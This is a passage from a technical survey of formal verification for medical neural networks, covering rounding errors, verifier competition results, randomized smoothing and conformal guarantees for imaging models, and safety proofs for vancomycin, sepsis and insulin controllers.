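The proofs above treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change a result. For example, a device might compute a dose as ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the dose equals x, so a verifier can prove that it never exceeds 6 when x is between 0 and 5. But near 100 million, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8. When x is 5, the sum rounds up to 100,000,008 and the device delivers a dose of 8.

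No sensible training run would produce such a bias, and rounding errors in real networks are usually tiny, but they matter when a property holds by a tiny margin. The dosing network's limit of 1.5 is safely above its maximum of 1, but if the limit were exactly 1, rounding could change the result. The verifier also rounds its own calculations. A well-designed verifier rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, as the French verifier PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

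This problem arose in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a rule on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they scored the tools twice. Under strict checking, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs and no errors. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last. Rounding may not fully explain the change, because NNV's entry that year could also fall back on sampling.

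For 2026, the organisers specified the reference software and let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the rule with zero tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software. For a medical device, it is sensible to prove a slightly stricter limit than the one required, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

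A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs on the device. In 2025, Edoardo Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark for this with 912 problems written as ordinary C code, including rounding. Its largest networks have about 170,000 parameters. Eight general software verifiers solved 11% of the problems on average and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%. Tools that account for exact rounding are therefore much less capable than those that ignore it.

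Compressing a network for a small device causes a related error by rounding the weights. NNV3 can treat each weight as an interval and verify all the resulting networks together. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, letting the weights of one layer vary by 0.2%, which is about the change caused by rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 certified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method certified 13. NNV3 does not yet model the integer arithmetic that such devices often use.

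### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. One benchmark in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 problems that its designers knew all had counterexamples, but NeuralSAT declared 12 of them proved, and CORA, a tool from Munich, declared 18 proved. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from a tool called nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, so a reviewer may reasonably question whether anyone has read the code.

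A counterexample needs no trust, since anyone can run the network on it. A bare claim of "proved" offers nothing similar to run, but a verifier can write down its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. For the dosing network the record would have two entries:

- If x ≤ 1, the dose is x. A dose above 1.5 would require 1 > 1.5.
- If x ≥ 1, the dose is 2 − x. Adding x ≥ 1 to 2 − x > 1.5 gives 2 > 2.5.

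The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, then adds up the inequalities in each case and checks that they lead to a contradiction. It needs no search or GPU, and it can use exact fractions, so it avoids the verifier's rounding errors as well as its bugs. Omri Isac and colleagues showed in 2022 how Reluplex-type solvers can produce the proof records it needs. These records can become very long because a large proof may contain many cases.

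The competition does not yet require such a record, though its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal. A manufacturer could ask for one sooner. The reviewer would then have to trust only that the short checking program works, that the rule is stated correctly, and that the network on the device matches the verified one, though rounding can still make the two differ.

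## Certifying large imaging models by sampling

Many imaging models are too large for the solvers and bounds described so far. One model that outlines the lungs in chest X-rays has 14.8 million parameters and produces 262,144 outputs, one for each pixel of a 512 by 512 image. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic methods on it in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, and both ran out of memory.

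Sampling methods run a large imaging network thousands of times on altered copies of an image and draw a statistical conclusion. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's single prediction with a vote among its predictions on noisy copies, and guarantees the result for every input within a radius of the image. Conformal reachability keeps the original network, but its guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

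### A vote among noisy copies

A smoothed classifier can be built from any classifier f. Given an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, it makes many copies of x and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel of each copy. It then runs f on each copy and outputs the class with the most votes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard guarantee for smoothed classifiers in 2019.

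Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a normally distributed number has a 99% chance of falling below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The radius R is an L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

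The formula is based on the worst possible f. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and if x moves slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The votes change fastest if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction x moves. If 99% of the original cloud is on the near side, that boundary is 2.33σ from x. After x moves a distance r, the winning class still gets at least Φ(2.33 − r/σ) of the votes. With σ = 0.25, that is 91% after a move of 0.25 and 50% after a move of 0.58, so the majority cannot change until x has moved at least 0.58.

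Nobody knows p exactly, so developers estimate it by counting votes. Suppose f puts all of 688 noisy copies in the same class. If the true probability were 0.99 or less, the chance of a unanimous vote would be at most 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 1 in 1,000. The developer can therefore use p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. A hospital that collects 1,000 such certificates should allow for about one being false. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would raise R only to 0.95.

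### What a radius of 0.58 covers

The same L2 radius allows a tiny change to every pixel or a large change to a few. The table shows how much each affected pixel can change in a 224 by 224 image, using the CT window of 400 HU from the earlier examples.

| Where the change falls | Grey levels out of 255 | HU |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel equally | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| A square of 10 by 10 pixels | 15 | 23 |
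| One pixel | 148 | 233 |

If the change is spread evenly across the image, the certificate covers less than one grey level per pixel. Ordinary CT noise is far larger. The lowest noise that Barca and colleagues measured, 3.5 HU, has an L2 norm of about 1.96 over the whole image, more than three times the certified radius. Covering that noise with p = 0.99 would require σ = 0.84, which is noise of 337 HU in a window only 400 HU wide.

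But the same radius can be too large for a small lesion. Adding a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 20 HU keeps the image within that radius. The certified classifier must therefore give the same answer with and without the patch, even if the patch is a tumour and the answer should change.

The guarantee also holds only for the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that installs f alone has no certificate. Making σ smaller brings the smoothed classifier closer to f, but at σ = 0 the certified region shrinks to a single image, according to VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the NNV documentation. If the hospital installs the smoothed classifier instead, it must run f hundreds of times per scan, and f must be accurate on very noisy images. A σ of 0.25 corresponds to 100 HU, roughly 18 to 29 times the noise of Barca and colleagues' scanners.

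Developers therefore train f on noisy images or remove the noise before f classifies them. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two medical applications of smoothing. In 2023, Laousy and colleagues combined it with diffusion models for segmentation, and in 2024, Hussein and colleagues adapted it to models that handle both images and text.

Segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of the whole image, makes smoothing harder because all the labels have to hold at once. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, require a pixel's label to win a fixed share τ of the votes, such as 0.95. Pixels that reach this threshold share the radius σ Φ⁻¹(τ), and the method leaves the others undecided. In Hashemi and colleagues' comparison, 12% of pixels in street scenes were undecided at a radius of 0.41 and 39% at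 0.82.

### Conformal reachability

Conformal reachability starts from one image, a set of permitted changes to it and a distribution over those changes, for example a uniform one. It then calculates a set that contains nearly all of the network's outputs.

1. Draw some changed images, run the network f on them, and build a simpler surrogate g whose full range of outputs can be calculated.
2. Draw fresh images for calibration. For each one, find the difference between f and g at every output, scale it by that output's typical error, and keep only the largest value as the image's score.
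3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.
4. Widen the surrogate's output set by the threshold, scaled back for each output.

If the surrogate's dose ranges from 0 to 1 and the widening is 0.05, the output set for f is −0.05 to 1.05. For a segmentation network, the set gives a range of scores for each label at each pixel. A pixel is robust if the range for its original label lies entirely above the others, and unknown if the top ranges overlap.

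Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues described the group's first version in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. It used a small ReLU network as the surrogate and found that network's outputs with star sets. This worked when few pixels varied, but NNV ran out of memory or time when many did. The newer version needs no second network. It compresses the sampled outputs to a few main directions and finds the smallest convex shape that contains them. The surrogate then moves each output of f to the nearest point of that shape.

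### Why 99.9% coverage takes 9,230 samples

The guarantee has two percentages, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of future random draws whose outputs fall inside the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration samples produce a set with the stated coverage. Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 needs 9,230 calibration samples for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence.

This number follows from a short calculation if the threshold is the second-largest score. Let t be the value that 99.9% of all possible scores stay below. The threshold is too low only if no more than one of the m calibration scores exceeds t. Each exceeds it with probability 0.001, so the chance of failure is

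0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹.

The first term is the chance that no score exceeds t, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. With 8,000 samples, the sum is 0.003, so the confidence is 99.7%. The sum first drops below 0.001 at 9,230 samples.

Using the largest score as the threshold would require only 6,905 samples, but a single outlier could then make the set too wide to be useful. Coverage of 99.99% at the same confidence takes ten times as many samples, about 92,000. Because each image contributes only one score, the count doesn't depend on the number of parameters or pixels, which is a real advantage for segmentation.

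### Why random inputs are a weaker promise than all inputs

Coverage of 99.9% allows one draw in 1,000 to fall outside the set, and the dangerous inputs may all be among those. Suppose a network misses a tumour only when 30 particular pixels all get brighter. Independent noise brightens each pixel half the time, so all 30 brighten together about once in a billion draws. A calibration set of 9,230 images will almost certainly not include such a case, and the guarantee will still be correct. A proof covering the same changes would have to account for this case, which could occur in a hospital if a badly calibrated detector brightened the whole region at once.

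Hashemi and colleagues' comparison on street scenes illustrates how much easier the weaker claim is to prove. At the same radius, smoothing left 39% of pixels undecided, an improved version of smoothing left 28%, and the conformal method left 0.08%. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantees differ. Each image consisted of about 6.3 million numbers, so a random change of length 0.82 typically moves the image only about 0.0003 in any given direction, including the most harmful one. Smoothing had to allow for the full 0.82 in that direction.

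The difference almost disappears when the change has only one unknown. If a developer draws 9,230 brightness shifts from a narrow range, neighbouring shifts are so close that they leave little room for a failure between them. This is another reason to describe a calibration error with one number instead of 262,144.

### Segmenting lungs and kidneys

Hashemi and colleagues tested their method on 200 chest X-rays from public collections, using the lung network that the deterministic tools could not handle. In some tests they allowed changes to the whole image within an L2 radius, and in others they darkened between 2,621 and 15,726 bright pixels, or 1% to 6% of the image. With 8,000 calibration samples per image, verification reached 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence and took an average of 5.6 minutes per image. Verifying a second network, which segments 304 by 304 images from the OCTA-500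 collection of retinal scans, took 9.8 minutes at the same coverage and confidence.

Hashemi and colleagues sampled a million altered versions of one street scene to test how conservative the sets are. About three in a million fell outside the set, while the guarantee allowed 1,000 in a million. The observed outputs filled 53% of the total width of the ranges, so some pixels that the method labels unknown may well be robust.

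A robust pixel may still have the wrong label, as with Athavale and colleagues' definition of robustness. The calibration also has to be repeated for every image, so 200 images take about 19 hours. This is practical for testing a model before release, but slow for a busy clinic.

Proof is still possible for much smaller medical images. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) extended star sets to a network that finds kidneys in three-dimensional scans. They trained it on 30 cases and shrank each scan to 32 by 32 by 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The image changes they considered included darkening, altered patches and beam hardening, a CT artefact that makes the centre of an image too dark.

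Completed runs took between 44 minutes and 159 hours. Others ran out of memory or were unfinished after a week. In the worst completed case, the number of voxels counted as fragile (their label could change) equalled a third of the number in the kidney. That case was beam hardening in a single layer of the scan, which has only one unknown, so a simple description of the input does not always make the proof quick. Stuart and Duggirala estimate that scans of 512 by 512 by 512 voxels would need a method at least 1,000 times more efficient.

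### Small medical classifiers, proved and measured

MedMNIST is a public collection of medical images, many of them shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, a size that makes deterministic verification feasible. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam trained small networks on its pneumonia X-rays and skin lesions. The networks correctly classified about 83% of the X-rays and 70% of the lesions. Two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, agreed on every case that both settled, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 71 cases that Marabou left open.

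DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam found more counterexamples when they shifted the brightness of the whole image than when they varied each pixel independently, and concluded that brightness shifts expose worse failures. But their brightness shifts went up to 10/255, while their independent changes went only up to 5/255. Independent changes of up to 5/255 already include a uniform shift of 5/255, so at equal size brightness shifts cannot cause more failures. The extra counterexamples must come from the larger shifts, or from failures that the tools missed among the independent changes. The experiment does show that these networks can fail under a modest change in exposure.

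Another option is to measure a model's probabilistic robustness to realistic changes, which is the probability that it still gives the correct label after a random change drawn from a stated distribution. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao measured this in July 2026 for two standard networks on PathMNIST, a MedMNIST set of bowel tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly.

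| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images, but hardly better under motion blur and slightly worse when the colours changed. These are measured rates, without a confidence bound. If they include all 7,180 test images, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. The rates don't show whether the simulated blur resembles the blur of a real slide scanner, which matters more than the sampling error.

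A developer can turn such a measurement into a guarantee for a single image without building a surrogate. If 6,905 randomly altered copies all get the correct label, then the probability that another copy altered in the same random way gets the correct label is at least 99.9%, with 99.9% confidence. A surrogate is worth building only when someone needs the range of outputs, as in segmentation.

### Can confidence be certified too?

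Clinicians may act on a model's confidence as well as its label, and a small change can distort the confidence while leaving the label alone. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where its confidence is 80%, it is right 80% of the time. CalCErt, published in October 2026, tries to limit how far calibration can drift when an image changes within an L2 radius R. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and calculates, for each bin,

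miscalibration after the change ≤ measured miscalibration + sampling error + L × R.

L is meant to be the fastest rate at which confidence can change with the image. With 200 images in a bin, the sampling error formula gives about 0.10 at 95% confidence.

Fillioux and colleagues tested vision transformers of three sizes and a ResNet-18 on 11 MedMNIST sets, using random noise and four kinds of deliberate attack. They set R = 0.1, which is less than one grey level per pixel even on a 28 by 28 image. On the eight sets where the calibration and test images were alike, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for the transformers. Bounds from two simpler methods held in about 30% to 50%.

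CalCErt does not produce a certificate in the strict sense. It estimates L from the gradient at each image, which can miss a nearby change in slope. In the dosing network, the neuron ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of zero at x = 0.95, so the estimate would predict no change, yet raising x by 0.1 raises the output to 0.05. The bound can also fail because its sampling term allows for an unlucky choice of images but not for labels that an attack flips. It was designed to hold with 95% confidence, but under some attacks it failed in 10% of bins.

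The bounds are also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the miscalibration measured on the test images. With a bound of 0.4, a clinician who reads "90% confident" could only rely on the model being right at least half the time. Fillioux and colleagues fairly describe the work as a first step.

### Which changes the certificates cover

| Change | Smoothing with pixel noise | Conformal reachability |
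|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every change within the L2 radius | Random draws from the chosen distribution |
| Brightness | At R = 0.58, shifts below one grey level | Yes, if the developer samples shifts |
| Rotation | Almost none | Yes, if the developer samples angles |
| Different scanner | No | No |
| Different mix of diseases | No | No |

Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels substantially, so the rotated image usually lies far outside an L2 radius of 0.58. Smoothing can add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. With a standard deviation of 5 degrees and p = 0.99, the same formula would give a radius of 11.6 degrees. In practice this radius needs a correction, because rotating a grid of pixels blurs it slightly and two small rotations don't exactly equal one large one. GSmooth, which Hao and colleagues published in 2022, extends smoothing to transformations of this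 kind. Conformal reachability can in principle handle any change that a program can generate at random, but Hashemi and colleagues tested only changes to pixel values.

Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the developer defines the set of images it covers. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for NNV, covers gamma correction, which changes brightness and contrast. It calculates the darkest and brightest versions of an image and lets each pixel vary between them. A proof over this set is valid for every gamma setting in the range. But the set also contains images that no gamma setting could produce, and one of these may make the proof fail.

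None of these methods covers a move to a different scanner unless someone can describe, as a formula or a program, how the new scanner changes an image. A different mix of diseases changes which images the model receives and how often a positive result is right, even if no individual image changes. A certificate for one image doesn't cover either effect.

CalCErt's results suggest that the bound can hold less often when the data change. On three sets of abdominal organ images whose calibration and test images differed, it often held in 60% or more of the bins for the transformers. For ResNet-18, it held in 23% to 57% of the bins, compared with at least 95% on the other sets.

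## Proving that a dosing or treatment controller stays within safe limits

A dosing controller treats the same patient repeatedly, and each dose changes the drug level it reads next. A controller that never gives more than 500 mg at a time can still poison a patient by giving 500 mg every hour, so a safety proof has to include a model of the patient as well as the network.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little vancomycin leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys, as happened to 31.7% of patients in one study the paper cites. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons. The paper proves that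 the modelled concentration never exceeds a set limit, no matter how many doses the network gives.

### The largest safe dose

The patient model is a standard one that treats the body as a single container of volume V. An absorption constant kₐ determines how fast the drug enters the blood, and an elimination constant kₑ determines how fast it leaves. If a patient swallows a dose D at time 0, the concentration after t hours is

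C(D, t) = D kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

It rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak comes at

t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

For example, suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and the limit is 20 mg/L. Then t* is ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.6 hours, and the peak concentration is 0.774 × D/V. If the patient's level is 12 mg/L before the new dose, that dose may add at most 8 mg/L, so the largest safe dose is 8 × 50 / 0.774, or about 517 mg.

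This calculation slightly overestimates the peak, because the existing 12 mg/L falls while the body absorbs the new dose. The true peak would be about 17.7 mg/L.

If f(c) is the dose that the controller gives at level c, and L is the limit, the general rule is

for all c from 0 to L: c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ L.

At the fixed time t*, the exponentials are constants. With the numbers above, the rule becomes c + 0.0155 × f(c) ≤ 20. This is linear in the network's input and output, so a verifier such as Marabou can check it.

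### From one dose to any number of doses

The rule covers a single dose. Sirman and colleagues extend it to all later doses by induction, proving the first case and then that each case follows from the one before.

1. The first dose keeps the level within the limit, by the rule.
2. Suppose the level has stayed within the limit until some later dose, when it is c. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so what remains of them can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most its own peak. By the rule, c plus that peak is at most L, so the level stays within the limit until the next dose.
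3. The same argument applies to the dose after that, and so on without end.

The second step works only if the time between doses is at least t*. If the controller in the example gave a dose every hour, it could start with 1,292 mg, and the level would be on course to peak at exactly 20 mg/L. An hour later the level would be 15.4 mg/L and still rising, so the rule would permit another 296 mg, and the level would climb to about 24 mg/L. This cannot happen with 12 hours between doses.

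The total in the theorem is the sum of the concentrations from the separate doses. This sum is exact because elimination in this model is proportional to concentration. Sirman and colleagues describe it as an overestimate, but it adds no safety margin.

### How Marabou and Rocq divide the work

Marabou can check a linear rule about a network, but it cannot handle exponentials or an endless series of doses. Rocq can handle both. It is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof that people have written. But a trained network is too large and complicated to reproduce inside a proof assistant. PyTorch, a common format for networks, has about 3,500 operations, and earlier attempts to bring trained networks into proof assistants supported only three (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive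 Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describes the same case study in more detail.

The proof therefore has two parts. Marabou shows that this particular network obeys the rule. About 1,200 lines of Rocq then show that any function obeying the rule keeps the concentration within the limit. A developer writes the rule once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. This removes the risk that someone proves one rule about the network and a slightly different one about the patient.

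Marabou verified that the trained network satisfies the rule. Rocq does not check this result but accepts the rule as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the whole theorem. The risk is real, because several verifiers have produced wrong results in the annual competitions. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to connect such checkers to Vehicle. For now, Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, which shows whether the network has changed since Marabou checked it.

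Two practical details show how easily such a proof can go wrong. The first is rounding. Vehicle cannot represent the exact exponentials, so the developer supplies a slightly low and a slightly high value for each, and Rocq confirms that the true value lies between them. Which value is the safe one to use depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. (In their explanation of this step, Sirman and colleagues have the two cases the wrong way round, but their code has them right.)

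Marabou does not handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues had to adjust the rule. While the level is at or below 99% of the limit (19.8 mg/L in the example), the level plus the new peak must stay strictly below the limit. Above 99%, the network must output a dose below a tiny threshold. The proof counts such a dose as zero, so the device must also treat it as zero.

### What the vancomycin proof leaves open

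The theorem sets a maximum drug concentration but no minimum, so a controller that gives almost no drug would satisfy it, even though its patients could die of their infections. A developer could add a minimum in the same linear form, for example that a feverish patient with a level below 10 mg/L must receive enough to reach 15 mg/L. But nobody has shown that this network treats infections well. Sirman and colleagues trained it on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a simple set of rules, and did not evaluate its performance because their aim was to demonstrate the method of proof.

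The equation also describes the wrong route of administration. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors give it by vein for systemic infections. nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* documents a published patient model with two compartments and an intravenous infusion. The model is based on data from 28 adults who received 1 g over 30 minutes to prevent infection during heart surgery. If the 517 mg in the example went into a vein over 30 minutes, it would raise the level by about 10 mg/L instead of 8, and the patient would reach 21.5 mg/L. The same proof strategy should work for an infusion, because the concentration also has a single peak proportional to the dose. But the change would require replacing the equation, the constants and much of the Rocq proof.

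Even if the equation is right, its constants must fit the patient. The Rocq part holds for any positive constants, provided that kₐ and kₑ differ, but each Marabou run covers only one set of values. The volume V is the hardest constant to handle. Sirman and colleagues adjusted it for age and weight when they simulated the training data, but could not do so in the rule, because weight is one of the network's inputs and the rule would no longer be linear. If a small patient has a volume of 35 litres instead of 50, the same 517 mg raises the level from 12 to about 21 mg/L. Verifying the network for the smallest plausible volume is a sensible precaution, because it also covers every larger one.

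The guarantee also covers only a limited range of patient conditions. Marabou checked the rule for ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Many healthy adults have a count below 7,500, so a patient could leave the verified range as they recover. Sirman and colleagues argue that changes in temperature and white cell count don't affect safety, because the rule is only about concentration. This is correct inside the range, where the rule holds for every combination of inputs, but the proof doesn't limit what the network could output outside it. A device could avoid this problem by replacing any temperature or white cell count outside the range with the nearest value inside it.

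The proof also has a gap for patients who already have vancomycin in their blood. The network uses the starting level to choose the first dose, but the theorem's modelled total includes only drug from the controller's own doses. Suppose the 12 mg/L in the example came from treatment at another hospital, and the controller adds its 517 mg. Twelve hours later the patient's true level is 7.1 mg/L, but the modelled total is 3.5 mg/L. A controller that uses the modelled total could then give 1,068 mg, and the true level would peak at about 22 mg/L. The theorem would still be correct, because the level from the controller's own doses never exceeds 20 mg/L.

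This gap is easy to close if the controller uses a measured blood level, which includes the leftover drug. The induction then works as before, with an extra term, c × e^(−kₑt), added to the total for the starting concentration. If the laboratory's reading can be up to 1 mg/L too low, however, the developer should prove the rule for a limit of 19 mg/L instead of 20.

### Sepsis treatment, where the outcome is a matter of chance

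In the vancomycin model, the same dose always has the same effect. Such an equation cannot predict whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will survive, so researchers can instead use a Markov decision process. This lists the states a patient can be in, the available treatments, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each treatment. Probabilistic model checking then calculates the exact probability of an outcome without simulating patients.

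*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a small example with two treatments. From the first state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients in the second state survive with probability 0.8. The overall survival probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with treatment A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with treatment B. Any policy (a rule for choosing treatments) must have a survival probability between 0.32 and 0.86.

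The patient model is a public benchmark called ICU-Sepsis, built from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients. Its developers grouped similar records into 716 states, each described by the average values of 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Gross added a starting state that reflects the mix of patients on admission. The 25 treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. COOL-MC labels the states with medical terms, such as "high SOFA" for the quarter of states with the worst organ failure scores, and passes the model to Storm, an established model checker.

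| Outcome | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| High SOFA score together with high lactate | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Gross also calculated that, whatever the treatment, at least 52.7% of patients will at some point have low blood pressure and at least 44.3% will have a high SOFA score. These figures include patients who arrived in that condition before the policy made any decision, which is partly why they do not measure the limits of medicine.

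Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments from the 47 averages. Its policy gives a survival probability of 87.51%, equal to the best possible. The match is unsurprising, because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, and a safety mechanism replaced any treatment that was not optimal during 25,000 further practice episodes. The useful result is that Storm could check the finished network, without that mechanism, in every state that its patients can reach.

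The explanation of the network's choices is more worrying because it suggests that the network relies heavily on the previous fluid dose. Gross removed the inputs one at a time and recalculated survival, which fell most without the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In a second test, which shuffled the values of each input, the same input was the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose instead of responding to the patient. Or it may use the previous dose to recognise which of the 716 groups the patient belongs to. In either case, the policy could fail at a hospital that gives fluids differently, and the survival figure does not reflect this risk.

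The survival figure is exact only for the model. With 716 states and 25 treatments, there are 17,900 state-treatment combinations, about one for each patient in the data. Each patient contributes several steps, but many of the probabilities must rest on few cases. Storm treats these estimates as exact, and a search for the best policy tends to favour treatments that looked good by luck, so 87.5% is probably too optimistic. The worst case of 63.3% may also be too optimistic, because doctors rarely gave reckless treatments, so the records contain little evidence of their effects. The data date from 2001 to 2012. Gross stresses that the benchmark is meant for testing algorithms and should not guide medical practice.

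### Insulin controllers outside the model that proved them safe

Work on insulin delivery directly tests how much a proof depends on its patient model. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller designed to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL without knowing when the patient will eat. The controller consists of a few formulas, with no neural network. The patient model has three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of insulin on glucose.

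The proof covers the two edges of the safe range. At 180 mg/dL, the controller commands its maximum insulin effect, which must lower glucose faster than the largest possible meal raises it. At 70 mg/dL, the controller stops the pump, but insulin already delivered keeps lowering glucose. The body's tendency to return to its normal level must therefore raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. For a patient whose normal level is 80 mg/dL, the model's average constants imply that this tendency raises glucose by 0.028 × (80 − 70) = 0.28 mg/dL per minute. The remaining insulin lowers glucose by its effect times 70, so the effect must be below 0.004 per minute. The theorem has six conditions of this kind, all of which must hold for its guarantee to apply.

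The proof also assumes that errors in the controller's estimates of glucose and insulin stay within fixed limits, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about one reading in 370 would exceed these limits. With a reading every five minutes, the assumption would fail about every 31 hours.

In 300 simulations with the three-quantity model, glucose never left the safe range, even when Singh and colleagues varied the patients and the meals. They then tried the same controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 changing quantities and six virtual patients.

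| Test | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time above 180 | Time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quantity model, 300 simulations | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 13-quantity simulator, no meals | 99.65% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 13-quantity simulator, three meals | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |

With three meals, glucose in the larger model was too high for an average of 95 minutes a day. The theorem rules this out only for the simpler model, and Singh and colleagues say that extending it to the larger one remains an open problem. The theorem does not yet account for the delay before insulin injected under the skin takes effect or for the lag in glucose sensors. Glucose was in range 93.4% of the time, above the international target of at least 70%, but this result comes from tests on six virtual patients and is not guaranteed by the proof.

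Controllers that learn by trial and error can also break safety limits when the patient changes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated patients, covering three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups, to test eight training algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Controllers that stayed within the limits during training often broke them with patients who were not part of the training.

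Kwon and colleagues use a shield, a program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. For each of the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose, a second network predicts the patient's glucose. The shield then makes the policy less likely to choose doses predicted to lead to unsafe glucose levels. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time in the safe range by 13% to 14%.

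This improvement comes without a guarantee, because the predictions can be wrong and the shield makes a dangerous dose less likely rather than forbidding it. The shield blocks all insulin recommendations below 60 mg/dL and recommends sugar instead. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, however, it switches off, because small prediction errors in that range led to repeated and unnecessary corrections. The shield alone would therefore not enforce even a simple rule such as "no insulin below 70 mg/dL". A developer could enforce that rule with a few lines of ordinary code that run after the network, and this code would be much easier to prove correct than the network.

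## Checking fairness by proof and by subgroup analysis

A dosing controller can keep every patient's drug level within safe limits and still leave women undertreated more often than men. Detecting this disparity requires comparing patients with each other, and different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model is fair.

Suppose a hospital offers follow-up care to every patient whose score reaches 6, where

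score = v + 2d + wm.

Here v is the number of hospital visits in the past year, d is the number of chronic diseases, m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and w is a weight set in training.

### Three definitions of fairness

Counterfactual invariance requires that changing only the sensitive attribute leaves the decision unchanged. If n stands for the other inputs and a and a′ for two values of the attribute, the rule is

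for all n, a, a′: class(f(n, a)) = class(f(n, a′)).

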